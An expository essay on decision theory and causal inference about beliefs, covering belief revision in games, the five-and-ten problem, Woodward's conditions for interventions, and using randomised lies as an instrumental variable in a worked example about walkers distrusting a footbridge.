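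Aumann's interpretation resembles an intervention that gives Bob a turn without changing what he thinks of Ann, whereas Stalnaker's lets Bob learn something from having a turn. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) argues more generally that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. This policy ranks the possibilities that the player has ruled out. Two Bobs who are equally certain that Ann will stop at once can both be rational, even if one would explain her continuing as a slip and the other as silliness.

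Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, also insists on separating causation from evidence. When players choose independently, one player's choice can't influence another's, but it can still be evidence about it, for example to somebody who knows that they had the same teacher. The same distinction applies to Ann's two turns. "If Ann continued now, she would still stop next time" can be true, since continuing once doesn't damage her judgement. "If Bob finds that she has continued, he will expect her to continue again" can also be true. The two claims are compatible, like the claims that somebody else killed Kennedy if Oswald didn't, and that nobody else would have if Oswald hadn't.

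If a third player, Carol, took Ann's second turn, a strange first move by Ann would usually give Bob no reason to doubt Carol, so he would stop. Accordingly, *Interactive beliefs, epistemic independence and strong rationalizability* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 1999) shows that one of its two solution concepts matches backward induction in games where nobody moves more than once. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) assumes that players may learn about an opponent from that opponent's earlier moves, but not from another opponent's moves. Only backward induction strategies then survive if each player moves once, but other outcomes can survive if somebody moves again.

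### The five-and-ten problem

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole wrote that events of probability zero are irrelevant when a person decides alone, but important in games. Stalnaker replies that this contrast comes only from how people have formulated decision theory and game theory. The five-and-ten problem suggests that he is right.

Ann can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she wants as much money as possible. Suppose she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To compare the options, she asks how likely she is to end up with $5 if she takes the $5 note:

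P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0 / 0

Conditioning on a rational agent's irrational act is undefined if that act has probability zero. Reading "if p, then q" as ruling out only the case where p is true and q is false doesn't help either. On that reading, "If I take the $5, I will get a million dollars" is true simply because the agent won't take the $5.

This gap does no harm to Ann, who has the $10 note, but it can lead another agent to take the $5 note. The problem comes from research on artificial agents that reason about their own programs. Suppose a program looks for proofs about what it would get from each note, and acts on the first pair of results it proves. One possible pair is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the program proved this pair first, it would take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second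 only because the program didn't take the $10. So the program can prove that if it proves the pair, the pair is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The program may therefore prove this pair first, depending on the order of its search, and take the $5.

A version with probabilities is closer to Bob's problem. Suppose Ann is confused 1% of the time. When confused, she picks a note at random and loses it 70% of the time. Suppose she is also certain that she takes the $5 whenever she is not confused. If she conditions on taking the $10, she has to conclude that she is confused and has a 70% chance of losing the note, so its expected value is $3. By the same method, the $5 note is worth about $4.98. She therefore takes the $5, which confirms her belief about herself.

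Her mistake is to treat her choice as evidence about her state of mind while she is still making it. That inference would be good for an observer, just as the walker's false belief was good evidence of carelessness.

### Cutting the act from its causes

Under causal decision theory, Ann evaluates each option by intervening on her choice. This cuts the arrow from confusion to the choice, so the probability of confusion stays at 1%. The $10 note is then worth 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $3 = $9.93, and the $5 note is worth just under $5. The calculation works even for an act of probability zero, because the model specifies what the act would lead to.

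Game theorists can build a similar idea into their definitions. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), players have counterfactual beliefs of the form "everyone else would still be rational even if I switched strategies". The definition deliberately covers only the other players, because a player who switches to a worse strategy and keeps her beliefs is no longer rational herself.

Bonanno points out that one could instead keep her rationality and change her beliefs about the other player. He discusses a proposal of this kind by Eduardo Zambrano, which has an odd result. A player makes a choice that gives her 0, although she correctly expects the other player to make a move against which the alternative would give her 1. If she had chosen the alternative, she would have expected a different move, against which her original choice gives 4 and the alternative only 2. Zambrano's definition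 counts the original choice as rational because it uses these hypothetical expectations, whereas ordinary definitions use her actual expectations and count it as a mistake.

Evidential decision theorists, who evaluate acts by conditioning on them, say that they can often reach the causal answer without cutting any arrows in the causal graph. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, illustrates this with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, much as Cheryl's potassium deficiency caused both her banana eating and her migraines. Smoking itself is harmless in the example, and if a person knows whether she has the gene, her smoking is no further evidence about cancer. Even if she doesn't know, the gene may work by producing a craving that she can feel, and conditioning on the craving has the same effect. This argument is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence".

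Ann could try conditioning on having a clear head. But she is certain that she takes the $5 whenever her head is clear, so taking the $10 with a clear head has probability zero, and the calculation is again undefined. Conditioning on a common cause works only if both acts are still possible given that cause. One fix is for her to choose at random one time in a thousand even when her head is clear, which applies Selten's trembling hand to her own choices. She can then calculate that taking the $10 with a clear head gets her $10. The drawback is that she sometimes does things she knows are bad, which matters little when she is choosing between banknotes but a lot when she is near a cliff.

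Another repair is to deny that Ann should assign probabilities to her present choice. Bonanno lists several philosophers who hold this view, among them Isaac Levi, who wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". While Ann deliberates, both notes are open possibilities, so she never has to suppose that she does something she is sure she won't do. She may still predict her later choices, which Itzhak Gilboa treats as the choices of a different agent. In the centipede game, Ann could have beliefs about her second turn while deciding what to do at her first. The view is harder to apply to a program that can read its own code, and so may be able to work out its choice before it finishes deliberating.

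Vassend thinks that evidential decision theorists can't keep borrowing in this way, because if they may justify their conditional probabilities however they like, nothing distinguishes their theory from the causal one. He also describes cases in which the best act won't influence the outcome the agent cares about, and argues that conditioning on common causes doesn't give the right answer in those cases.

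Some defenders of conditional probabilities appeal to betting. If an agent's estimate of what an act would bring about differs from her estimate given that she performs it, a bookmaker can trade with her at one price before she chooses and at the other while she chooses, and make money whenever she performs the act. But bets that depend on an act are void if she doesn't perform it, so the argument doesn't constrain the estimates that caused the problem, which were for acts she is certain to avoid.

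Someone who accepts the causal remedy must still decide where to intervene. Anna Salamon's essay *Decision theory* compares three options using Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. If the agent intervenes on her action, the contents of the closed box don't change, and she should take both boxes. If she intervenes on the brain or circuitry that produces the action, the prediction changes too, because the predictor examined that circuitry, and she should take only the closed box. If she intervenes on the output of the abstract computation she carries out, she should again take only the closed box. This third intervention also changes what she should expect from other agents who carry out the same computation, even if none of them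 can examine her.

Some writers conclude that there is no single correct counterfactual. They compare counterfactual expectations to the probabilities a person starts with before seeing any evidence, which rationality constrains but doesn't fix. One constraint is that if an agent performs an act, what it said would happen must happen. On this view, an agent may expect $10 from the $10 note whatever it has proved about its own choice. But the constraint can expose false expectations only about acts the agent performs, and an agent that expects $3 from the $10 note won't take it.

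## Setting a belief: what counts as an intervention on a mind

Causal decision theory cut the arrow from Ann's confusion to her choice of banknote. To find out what distrusting the bridge does to walkers, we cut the arrow from carelessness to the belief. Suppose that something makes every walker believe the bridge is rotten, whatever her judgement is like, and changes nothing else. All of them take the detour, as they would if the ranger lied to everyone, and the risk is the same:

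P(lost | do(believes rotten)) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

If something made all the walkers believe that the bridge is sound, they would all cross and nobody would get lost. Distrusting the bridge therefore raises the risk of getting lost by 15 percentage points. The risk is 47 points higher among walkers who distrust the bridge of their own accord than among those who trust it, so about two thirds of that gap comes from the sort of people who distrust sound bridges. Setting the belief also leaves the share of walkers with a map unchanged, whereas that share is lower among walkers who already distrust the bridge.

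We can estimate Ana's chance of getting lost a little better, because we know that she trusted the bridge. The counterfactual takes three steps. First, we use her actual belief to infer how likely she is to be careless. Out of 1,000 walkers, 882 careful and 50 careless ones trust the bridge, so the probability that she is careless is 5%, half of what it was before we knew her belief. Second, we set her belief to "rotten". Third, we work out what follows. About 88 of the 882 careful walkers and 30 of the 50 careless ones would get lost on the detour, which is 118 out of 932, or 13%.

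Everyone who crosses the bridge does so safely, so we learn nothing from Ana's safe crossing about how she would have managed in the woods. With Ted and the asbestos, the answer depended on how his luck with exposure was related to his luck without it. Here we need only assume that luck in judging the bridge is independent of luck on the detour.

| What we suppose | Probability that she is careless | Probability that she gets lost |
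|---|---|---|
| We find that a walker distrusts the bridge | 74% | 47% |
| Something makes a walker distrust it, and we know nothing else about her | 10% | 15% |
| Something had made a walker distrust it who in fact trusted it | 5% | 13% |

The detour is equally dangerous in every row. Only the mix of careful and careless walkers changes, and finding the belief is the only supposition that raises the share of careless walkers. If we already knew that Ana was careful, all three calculations would give 10%, because we could learn nothing more about her judgement from her belief.

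### Woodward's conditions

So far we have said only that "something" sets the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward requires this something to meet to count as an intervention. He always defines an intervention on one variable with respect to another, in this case on the belief with respect to getting lost.

The intervention must be the only thing that determines the belief. An ordinary warning doesn't meet this condition, because whether a walker believes it also depends on what she can see of the bridge and how carefully she looks. The expert forgery came close, because it convinced nearly everyone who read it, and 15% of those people got lost, close to the calculated rate. The forgery that misspelled "engineer" worked far better on careless readers than on careful ones, and 27% of the people it convinced got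 lost. The more a walker's own judgement affects what she believes, the more her belief is again evidence about her. A hard intervention removes the influence of all the usual causes of a belief, while a soft one adds a new cause and leaves the usual ones in place.

As with the barometer, the intervention must also affect the outcome only through its target. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a useless drug whose recipients recover because of the placebo effect. If a stranger frightened walkers so badly that they couldn't read signposts, or got them drunk until they believed him, distrust of the bridge would look more dangerous than it is. Effects of the belief itself are allowed, including further beliefs a walker infers from it.

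An intervention must also have no cause that affects the outcome in some other way. Suppose the stranger prefers to warn people who look careless. He warns 80% of the careless walkers and 20% of the careful ones, and everyone he warns believes him. Of the 260 people he warns, 66 get lost, which is 25% instead of 15%. It makes no difference that he chose freely whom to warn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an experimenter can freely decide to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, and the needle will then predict storms as well as ever. Tossing a coin to decide whether to warn each walker would solve the problem.

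Finally, the other causes of getting lost must stay the same, except those on the path through the belief. If the stranger warned everybody on Saturday and nobody on Sunday, and fog came down on Saturday, someone comparing the two days would wrongly attribute the fog's effect to the belief. If the stranger warned a random half of the walkers each day, the warned and unwarned walkers would face the same fog.

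Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that some treatments change people so radically that, even with random assignment, the treated group no longer matches the untreated one, and that researchers can't detect the mismatch from the data. Losing one's religion might be such a treatment, though losing confidence in a footbridge probably isn't.

Pearl's do(X = x) is less demanding than Woodward's conditions, since it doesn't require that any process could set the variable in this way. Some philosophers also require that the intervention be possible, and the encyclopedia suggests a generous reading of "possible", on which we need only a coherent description of the intervention and a way to work out its results. Making someone distrust a sound bridge easily meets this standard, since sensible people sometimes believe false reports. Making someone believe that seven is even while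 they still understand arithmetic probably doesn't. We could write the belief into a model, but nothing would determine what such a person would do when asked to share seven apples equally between two children.

### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Conditioning and intervening give different answers, but Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* shows that we can represent every intervention in a causal model as conditioning on richer information. When we learn that the walker has the belief, we condition on the belief alone, but when we learn that something *made* her have it, we also condition on her background being whatever it was before. In the bridge example, this means averaging the risk for each type of walker using the original shares of 90% and 10%. Learning only that she has the belief would shift those shares to 26% and 74%.

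Doing this in general runs into a problem. If the background conditions and the rules imply that a walker trusts the bridge, the probability that she has this background and distrusts the bridge is zero, so conditioning on it gives 0/0, as it did for Ann and the $5 note. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* avoids this by adding possibilities that break the model's rules and giving each of them some probability. Conditioning on all the rules holding then gives the original model. Conditioning on the walker believing that the bridge is rotten, and on every rule holding except perhaps the one for that belief, gives the result of the intervention.

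The method extends to interventions that work only some of the time. Suppose a hypnotist succeeds with 80% of walkers, careful and careless alike, and leaves the rest trusting the bridge. Then 12% of all walkers get lost. Huber shows that this matches the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on evidence that changes how probable something is without making it certain.

The result means that the two operations don't need two kinds of probability. It also makes at least one version of causal decision theory a special case of evidential decision theory, for agents who condition on everything they know, including the fact that they themselves are causing the act.

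The equivalence doesn't make 47% the right answer to a causal question. The description of what we have learned still contains causal knowledge, because we have to know which rule to suspend and which to keep before we can say in which possibilities something made the walker distrust the bridge. Huber proves that without causal assumptions, learning that something is true is no different from learning that it has been made true. The equivalence also requires the background conditions to be equally probable with and without the intervention, and the kindly stranger who seeks out careless walkers violates that requirement. And a theorem about possibilities can't establish that forgers, hypnotists or surgeons can set a belief in the required way.

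### Does surgery on a belief remove the reasoning?

An intervention that meets all of Woodward's conditions is often called surgical, because it fixes one variable completely and affects others only through it. The philosopher John Campbell thinks this causes trouble when the variable is a state of mind. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell aims to extend the interventionist account to psychology, and one of the problems is how reasons can be causes.

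In *Mental Causation*, Brewer says that when somebody acts for a reason, her action depends causally on what she believes or wants and also makes sense in light of her other attitudes. Something similar seems true of the belief itself. *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain 2011) discusses the plausible idea that a person holds a belief *on the basis of* her reasons only if they help to cause it. A surgical intervention on the belief removes the reasons' causal contribution. Ana would look at solid planks and be convinced that they were rotten, with no idea why. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman 2018) presents Campbell as arguing that the surgical requirement has this consequence for psychological states generally, and that the interventionist account needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

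The objection concerns more than one missing input, because a belief differs from a phrase that keeps running through someone's head partly in that it responds to evidence and fits in with other things the person thinks. If the surgery destroys those connections, we may learn what people do when they have an obsession about bridges instead of what they would do if they believed something about them. The worry is especially pressing for anyone who thinks that we ascribe beliefs by finding the ones that make best sense of a person's behaviour. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that beliefs ascribed in this way can still be real causes by interventionist standards, but a belief that fits nothing else about Ana would be hard to ascribe to her.

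This suggests dropping the requirement that the intervention be the belief's only cause. We could give Ana a reason to distrust the bridge and let her judge it for herself. She could then explain why she took the detour. But careful and careless people respond differently to reasons, so her belief would again be evidence of how careful she is. An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who was offered the reason with everyone who wasn't, whatever they ended up believing.

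Before accepting that consequence, we can ask whether the problem is special to minds. If someone holds a barometer's needle at "low", the barometer no longer measures air pressure, but we can still sensibly ask what the low reading would do, such as whether it would keep a fisherman at home. Campbell's answer is that the held needle is still at "low", while a belief cut off from all reasons may no longer be a belief.

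Experiments on perception show that researchers can change a mental state without badly disrupting the rest of the mind. People looking at a picture of a shaded disc tend to assume that the light comes from above, and this assumption affects whether they see a bump or a dent. Suitable training can shift the assumption, and the same picture then looks different. Participants also form other beliefs, such as the belief that they have taken part in an experiment, but these affect how the disc looks, if at all, only through the assumption about light. The training can therefore count as an intervention on that assumption *with respect to* how the disc looks, even though it also changes other things in the participant's mind.

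Explanations of this kind describe what would be different if a mental state were different, and can leave out the mechanism in between. Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have both criticised the view that a good explanation must describe the mechanism. Siegel and Craver (2023) defend mechanistic explanation against this criticism, but warn against treating the two approaches as rivals. The perception experiments are more obviously limited in what they show about Campbell's objection, because people don't hold the assumption about light for reasons they could give, so shifting it doesn't cut them off from any such reasons.

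An agent can stay rational under a surgical intervention, although the objection is right that such an intervention, by definition, separates her belief from the reasons that would normally produce it. The intervention suspends only the rule for how she forms this belief and leaves the rules for how she acts on it unchanged. Ana takes the detour because she doesn't want to fall into a river, and she reads the signposts as well as she ever did. Her detour depends on her belief and makes sense in light of it, which is all that Brewer requires. To study how her reasons produce the belief, we can intervene on the reasons and leave the belief free to respond.

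The objection does succeed if the belief has to last. Someone with good judgement who distrusted solid planks would wonder why, take another look and change her mind. To keep the belief in place, we would have to prevent that second look, much as we have to keep pressing on the needle. If Ana uses the same judgement on planks and on signposts, suppressing it would also make her more likely to get lost. In the worst case, every walker would become as bad at following the detour as the careless ones, and 60% would get lost instead of 15%. The surgery would then affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the belief, which breaks one of Woodward's conditions.

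How serious this is depends on the belief and how long it has to last. A walker needs only a few seconds of distrust to turn off into the woods. If a belief has to survive a week of contrary evidence, giving the person a convincing reason works better than surgery, because her own judgement then sustains the belief.

Campbell accepts that experiments can establish general claims about minds. According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, his 2020 book treats "humiliation causes depression" like "salt causes heart disease", as a general claim that we establish from what happens under interventions, above all in randomised trials. Campbell thinks we know about particular cases, such as whether Sally's humiliation caused her depression, in a partly independent way, by imaginatively understanding the person. On this view, a trial could establish the 15%, but we would need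 to follow Ana's thinking to find out whether distrust would have led her astray.

### Ways of setting a belief

Methods of changing what people believe differ in how firmly they fix the belief and in how much of the person's reasoning they leave intact.

| Method | How completely it fixes the belief | How much reasoning it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, such as planks painted to look rotten | Only as far as she notices it and finds it convincing | All of it |
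| Testimony, true or false | Only as far as she trusts the speaker | All of it, including her judgement of the speaker |
| Suggestion, such as hypnosis | Well in some people and badly in others | Most of it, though she doesn't weigh this claim properly |
| Drugs | Badly, since a drug may make her suspicious but not of one particular bridge | Often much less than before |
| Brain stimulation | Well for some perceptions, but nobody knows how to produce a chosen belief | Depends on what else the current affects |
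| Stipulation in a model | Completely | All of it, by assumption |

Evidence and testimony work through a person's reasoning, so they leave it intact but can't guarantee the resulting belief. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that it is permissible to change someone's mind by argument but not by slipping her a drug, because people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons. A method that respects this right has to leave the person free to reject what it offers, so it will usually be a soft intervention.

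Drugs tend to have the opposite fault of being fat-handed, which means that they change other causes of the outcome along with their target. A drug might make walkers suspicious of bridges but also bad at reading maps. Brain stimulation can be more precise. Stimulating cells in V5, a region that processes visual motion, can change how fast something seems to move. But a belief about a particular bridge has no known location in the brain, and anyone who found the brain state it consists in would still have to separate the belief's effects from those of the brain state. Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, asks more broadly whether direct interventions on the brain, particularly deep brain stimulation, threaten a person's agency.

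Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, expects psychological interventions to be both soft and fat-handed, and says that there are currently no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. The combination is the problem, because a soft intervention can still show whether a belief has an effect if it is randomly assigned and affects the outcome only through that belief. Random assignment can't fix a fat-handed intervention, because everyone who receives the treatment also receives its side effects.

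Eronen adds that researchers can realistically achieve causal control only over groups, and that findings about groups don't carry over to individuals. The bridge example supports the second point. The 932 walkers who trust the bridge have an average chance of 13% of getting lost on the detour, but the chance is 10% for 882 of them and 60% for the other 50.

Only stipulation fixes the belief completely and leaves all the reasoning intact, and it does so in a model, where no actual person's belief changes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network trained on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences among 24 places and a list of which ones it believed to be open. The network learned to infer both from a pedestrian's movements, and predicted the destination from these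 inferences and the walk so far. Halfway through a walk, the researchers changed the network's inferred belief about the true destination to "closed". The predicted probability of that destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, to allow for repeated walks, only the effect for new pedestrians remained clearly significant. Replacing the inferred preferences had much larger effects, of roughly 14 to 34 points. These are all effects on the network's prediction. The simulated pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed, so the same change of belief in one of them would have reduced the probability to zero. The researchers also gave the simulated pedestrians the changed beliefs and let them choose again, and the network's first guess matched the new choice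 only 6% to 9% of the time. This comparison relied on beliefs and rules of choice that the researchers had written themselves, and they would have neither for real pedestrians.

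## Using a lie as the intervention: conditions and calculation

Doering and colleagues could change a belief in their network directly. Nobody can do that to a real walker, but a stranger can set her belief by telling her that the bridge is rotten, provided she believes him.

### Why a lie counts as a manipulation

In the causal sense, a manipulation is any outside action that changes a variable so that we can see the variable's effects. A lie to Ana changes what she believes, and it comes from outside because her judgement played no part in what the stranger said. The stranger can also toss a coin to decide whether to lie, so that his decision doesn't depend on how careless she is or on the state of the bridge. We then learn nothing about her judgement from the fact that he lied.

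Ana can still refuse to believe him, so the lie is a soft intervention. The calculation must therefore account for what we learn about her from her response.

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) develops a formal logic of lying. On his definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend others to believe it. A lie may turn out to be true. People who say what they believe are truthful even if they are mistaken, and people who assert something they have no opinion on are bluffing.

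For an experiment, the speaker's honesty matters less than what determines what he says. A ranger who sincerely but wrongly thinks the bridge is rotten can change walkers' beliefs as well as any liar. A compulsive liar would be useless, because he says "rotten" whenever the bridge is sound and "sound" whenever it is rotten, so his words depend on its condition as closely as an honest man's do. The best speaker hasn't looked at the bridge and lets a coin toss decide whether he says "rotten" or "sound". Van Ditmarsch would call him a bluffer. We can use the simpler case of a stranger who knows that the bridge is sound and lets the coin decide whether he lies or says nothing.

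### Separating the belief from the fact

Truthful news changes beliefs too, but what it says depends on the facts. There are four combinations of bridge and belief:

| | The bridge is sound | The bridge is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| She believes it is sound | She crosses safely | She falls in |
| She believes it is rotten | She takes a detour she doesn't need | She takes the detour and stays dry |

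If everyone told the truth and everyone believed it, we would only see the top left and bottom right cells. Comparing those two mixes the effect of the belief with the effects of whatever else goes with a rotten bridge. Suppose floods rot bridges and also wash away signposts, so that 20% of careful walkers and 70% of careless ones would get lost on the detour beside a rotten bridge. Then 25% of the walkers who are truthfully told that a bridge is rotten get lost, compared with none of those who are truthfully told that it is sound. A lie at a sound bridge puts walkers in the bottom left cell, where the signposts are still standing. If everybody believes the lie, 15% get lost, so the other 10 of the 25 percentage points come from the missing signposts.

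An experimenter can sometimes change people's beliefs without lying or changing the facts. If many walkers wrongly distrusted a sound bridge, she could tell a random half of them the truth. But this method only corrects beliefs. Ana already has the true belief, so to see what she would do with the false one, somebody has to mislead her.

A lie about what people know or do can become true because it was told, whereas a lie that planks are rotten doesn't make them rot. Van Ditmarsch shows this with a riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, which shows that she doesn't have 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne reasons that he must have 1, because with 1 he could now work out that she has 2, and she mistakenly announces that she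 knows his number. Bill had been wondering whether she had 2 or 4, and with 4 she could not have believed him. He now knows that she has 2, so what he said has become true. Similarly, an experimenter who told walkers that everyone was avoiding the bridge might cause them to avoid it.

### The calculation

The stranger tosses a coin for each walker and warns those for whom it lands heads. When he tells them that the bridge is rotten, 60% of careful walkers and 90% of careless ones believe it. Walkers he doesn't warn form their opinions as before. For every 1,000 walkers in each group, we get:

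| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Careful walkers who believe the bridge is rotten | 18 | 540 |
| Careless walkers who believe the bridge is rotten | 50 | 90 |
| Everyone who believes it | 68 | 630 |
| Everyone who gets lost | 32 | 108 |

The warning raises the share of walkers who distrust the bridge from 6.8% to 63% (56.2 percentage points) and the share who get lost from 3.2% to 10.8% (7.6 points). Because a coin flip determined who heard the warning, we can already conclude that the warning caused the 7.6-point rise. This effect of hearing the lie is smaller than the effect of believing it, because many walkers don't believe the stranger and a few would have distrusted the bridge anyway.

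If the warning gets people lost only by changing their minds about the bridge, then the whole rise in getting lost must come from the people whose minds it changed. We can therefore divide one rise by the other:

effect of the belief = (10.8% − 3.2%) / (63% − 6.8%) = 7.6 / 56.2 ≈ 13.6%

Statisticians call a variable that they use in this way, here the warning, an instrumental variable.

We can check the answer because we invented the walkers and know which of them are careless. The warning changes the minds of 522 careful walkers and 40 careless ones. About 52 of these careful walkers and 24 of the careless ones get lost on a detour they would not otherwise have taken. That is about 76 out of 562, or 13.6%. The experimenter can get the same figure without knowing who is careless or which of the 630 believers would have distrusted the bridge without a warning.

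Of the 630 believers among the warned walkers, 108 get lost, or 17%. This simpler calculation gives too high a figure because the 630 include the 68 who would have distrusted the bridge anyway, and most of those 68 are careless.

### Whose risk the 13.6% measures

When we set the belief for every walker, 15% got lost. The ratio is lower because it covers only the people whom the lie persuades, and 7% of them are careless, compared with 10% of all walkers. A different lie would persuade different people. Two more are available from earlier, the expert forgery and the report that misspelled "engineer":

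| Lie | Careful walkers who believe it | Careless walkers who believe it | Rise in belief | Rise in getting lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forgery | 90% | 98% | 84.0 points | 10.8 points | 12.9% |
| Stranger's warning | 60% | 90% | 56.2 points | 7.6 points | 13.6% |
| Misspelled report | 20% | 90% | 20.2 points | 4.0 points | 19.9% |

All three ratios are correct. They differ because a fifth of the people who believe the misspelled report are careless, and careless people are more likely to get lost.

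Even a lie that convinced everybody would give 12.7%, because it could not change the minds of the 68 walkers in every 1,000 who already distrust the bridge. This is the 13% that we calculated earlier for walkers who, like Ana, in fact trusted the bridge. To recover the 15%, the experimenter also needs a message that convinces those 68 that the bridge is sound, which happens to be true. It would keep 32 of them from getting lost, an effect of 47%. Weighting each effect by the size of its group gives

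0.932 × 12.7% + 0.068 × 46.8% ≈ 15%

So we cannot measure the effect of the belief on everyone with a single lie. This matters little for a question about Ana, because we know that she trusted the bridge. A lie could therefore have persuaded her, unless she would have seen through it.

### How the calculation can go wrong

The ratio is correct only if the stranger chooses at random whom to warn, enough walkers believe him, the warning affects getting lost only through the belief, and the warning makes nobody less likely to think the bridge is rotten.

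Suppose he warns 80% of careless walkers and 20% of careful ones, as the kindly stranger did earlier, and they believe him at the usual rates. The ratio is then 30%, more than twice the correct figure. Checking who packed a map the night before can reveal the problem, because a warning at the bridge can't affect that. If a coin toss decided whom to warn, about 90% of both the warned and the unwarned walkers should have a map. With the kindly stranger, 78% of the warned walkers have one and 94% of the others do. Similar percentages wouldn't prove that the choice was fair, because the groups could still differ in something nobody recorded.

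When hardly anyone believes the lie, the ratio becomes too noisy to be useful, though it isn't biased in any obvious direction. If there are 1,000 walkers in each group, chance alone typically makes the numbers who get lost differ by about 8. If the warning persuades only 10 walkers, dividing 8 by those 10 moves the estimate by 80 percentage points, far more than the effect we want to measure. With the stranger's ordinary warning, chance moves it by only about 2 points. The experimenter can easily detect this problem by asking people what they believe or watching which way they go.

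The requirement that the warning work only through the belief is the exclusion restriction, one of Woodward's conditions applied to the lie. If the stranger shouts and makes people so nervous that their risk of getting lost on the detour rises by 5 percentage points, about 140 of every 1,000 warned walkers get lost instead of 108. The ratio is then 19%, which wrongly includes the effect of the shouting as an effect of the belief.

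Whether nervousness counts as an error depends on where it comes from. If believing that the bridge is rotten makes people nervous, then nervousness is one of the belief's effects. The walkers who distrust the bridge without a warning are then nervous too, and the ratio of 18.6% is correct. So a violation can't be inferred from a high ratio. Even two lies with different ratios may both be sound, since the misspelled report gave 20% without making anyone nervous.

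The experimenter can look for side effects among people whose minds the warning can't change. She could ask walkers for their opinion first and then have the stranger warn a random half of those who already distrust the bridge. They take the detour either way, so if 52% of those warned get lost but only 47% of the others do, something other than the belief must be responsible. She would need around 3,000 such walkers to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and to find them she would have to question more than 40,000 people. If she instead locked the bridge so that everybody had to take the detour, she would need only about 1,800 walkers to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 15% lost without a warning and 20% with one. To find out whether the shouting or the belief makes people nervous, she could have the stranger say the same words calmly. Tests like these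 can rule out particular side effects, but never all of them, so the exclusion restriction always rests partly on judgement.

The last requirement fails if some walkers are contrary. A man who thinks that strangers always lie may have distrusted the bridge until a stranger told him it was rotten. Suppose a warning persuades 100 careful walkers that the bridge is rotten but makes 20 careless, contrary walkers start trusting it. The number of people who distrust the bridge rises by 80. Of the newly persuaded, 10 get lost, but 12 of the contrary walkers who would have got lost on the detour now cross the bridge safely. The number who get lost therefore falls by 2, and dividing this change by 80 gives −2.5%. This negative ratio suggests that distrusting the bridge protects people, although it protects nobody in either group.

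The experimenter can't detect contrary walkers from the totals, since belief still goes up overall. Asking people before and after the warning might reveal them. But some people change their minds without any warning, so the experimenter has to compare the warned walkers with walkers whom the stranger left alone.

### Three kinds of listener

So far we have assumed that 60% of careful walkers believe the stranger. Van Ditmarsch's logic helps explain what this figure depends on. It represents a person's beliefs by the set of situations she considers possible, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. A walker who is undecided about the bridge thinks it could be sound or rotten. When she hears that it is rotten and believes this, she discards the possibility that it is sound.

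She would do the same if the statement were true. It is a principle of the logic that lies and truthful announcements have the same effect on the beliefs of a listener who believes what she hears. This makes a lie useful as an intervention, because her belief now depends on what she hears and what she believed before, and no longer on the actual state of the bridge.

The difficulty comes when she already believes the opposite, as Ana does. Van Ditmarsch considers three ways in which a listener might respond.

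A listener who believes whatever she is told discards the only possibility she had left, that the bridge is sound. She then considers nothing possible, which in this logic means she believes every statement, including that the bridge is rotten and that it is sound. The lie has given her the belief we wanted but also left her with its opposite, so we can't say which way she will walk. Van Ditmarsch compares such listeners to characters in the film *The Invention of Lying*. When the hero tells his friends in a café that he has only one arm, they commiserate with him, although he is gesturing with both.

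A sceptical listener rejects whatever contradicts her current beliefs. If she has already seen that the planks are sound, the stranger can't persuade her otherwise. He should tell her the lie a mile before the bridge, when she has not yet formed an opinion. By the same rule, she would then keep believing the lie even after she reached the bridge and saw sound planks. Sceptics this strict must be rare, but the example shows that the same lie told to the same person can succeed or fail depending on when she hears it.

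A sceptic who rejects a lie can still change her mind about something else. In the version of the logic that includes the speaker, she charitably concludes that the stranger believes what he said but is mistaken. This changes her opinion of him but not her belief about the bridge. If she would otherwise have relied on him for directions, the lie affects where she goes without changing that belief, which breaks the exclusion restriction. This does no harm in our example only because she crosses the bridge and needs no directions to do so.

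The third kind of listener accepts the news and revises her other beliefs to fit. She ranks conceivable situations by plausibility and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones. To accept that the bridge is rotten, she moves some situation with a rotten bridge to the top. In that situation, fresh paint might hide the rot, or the council might neglect everything on the path, including the signposts. Either way she believes that the bridge is rotten, but she may trust the signposts only in the first case.

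Of the three, only the listener who revises can start out trusting the bridge, come to distrust it and still have coherent beliefs. The intervention on Ana therefore assumes that she is this kind of listener. Real walkers are probably a mixture. The logic can't supply the 60%, because it doesn't assign probabilities to listeners believing a speaker. None of the three responds to a plain statement about the bridge by believing its opposite, so contrary walkers would have to be a fourth kind.

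### Manipulation in the causal and the moral sense

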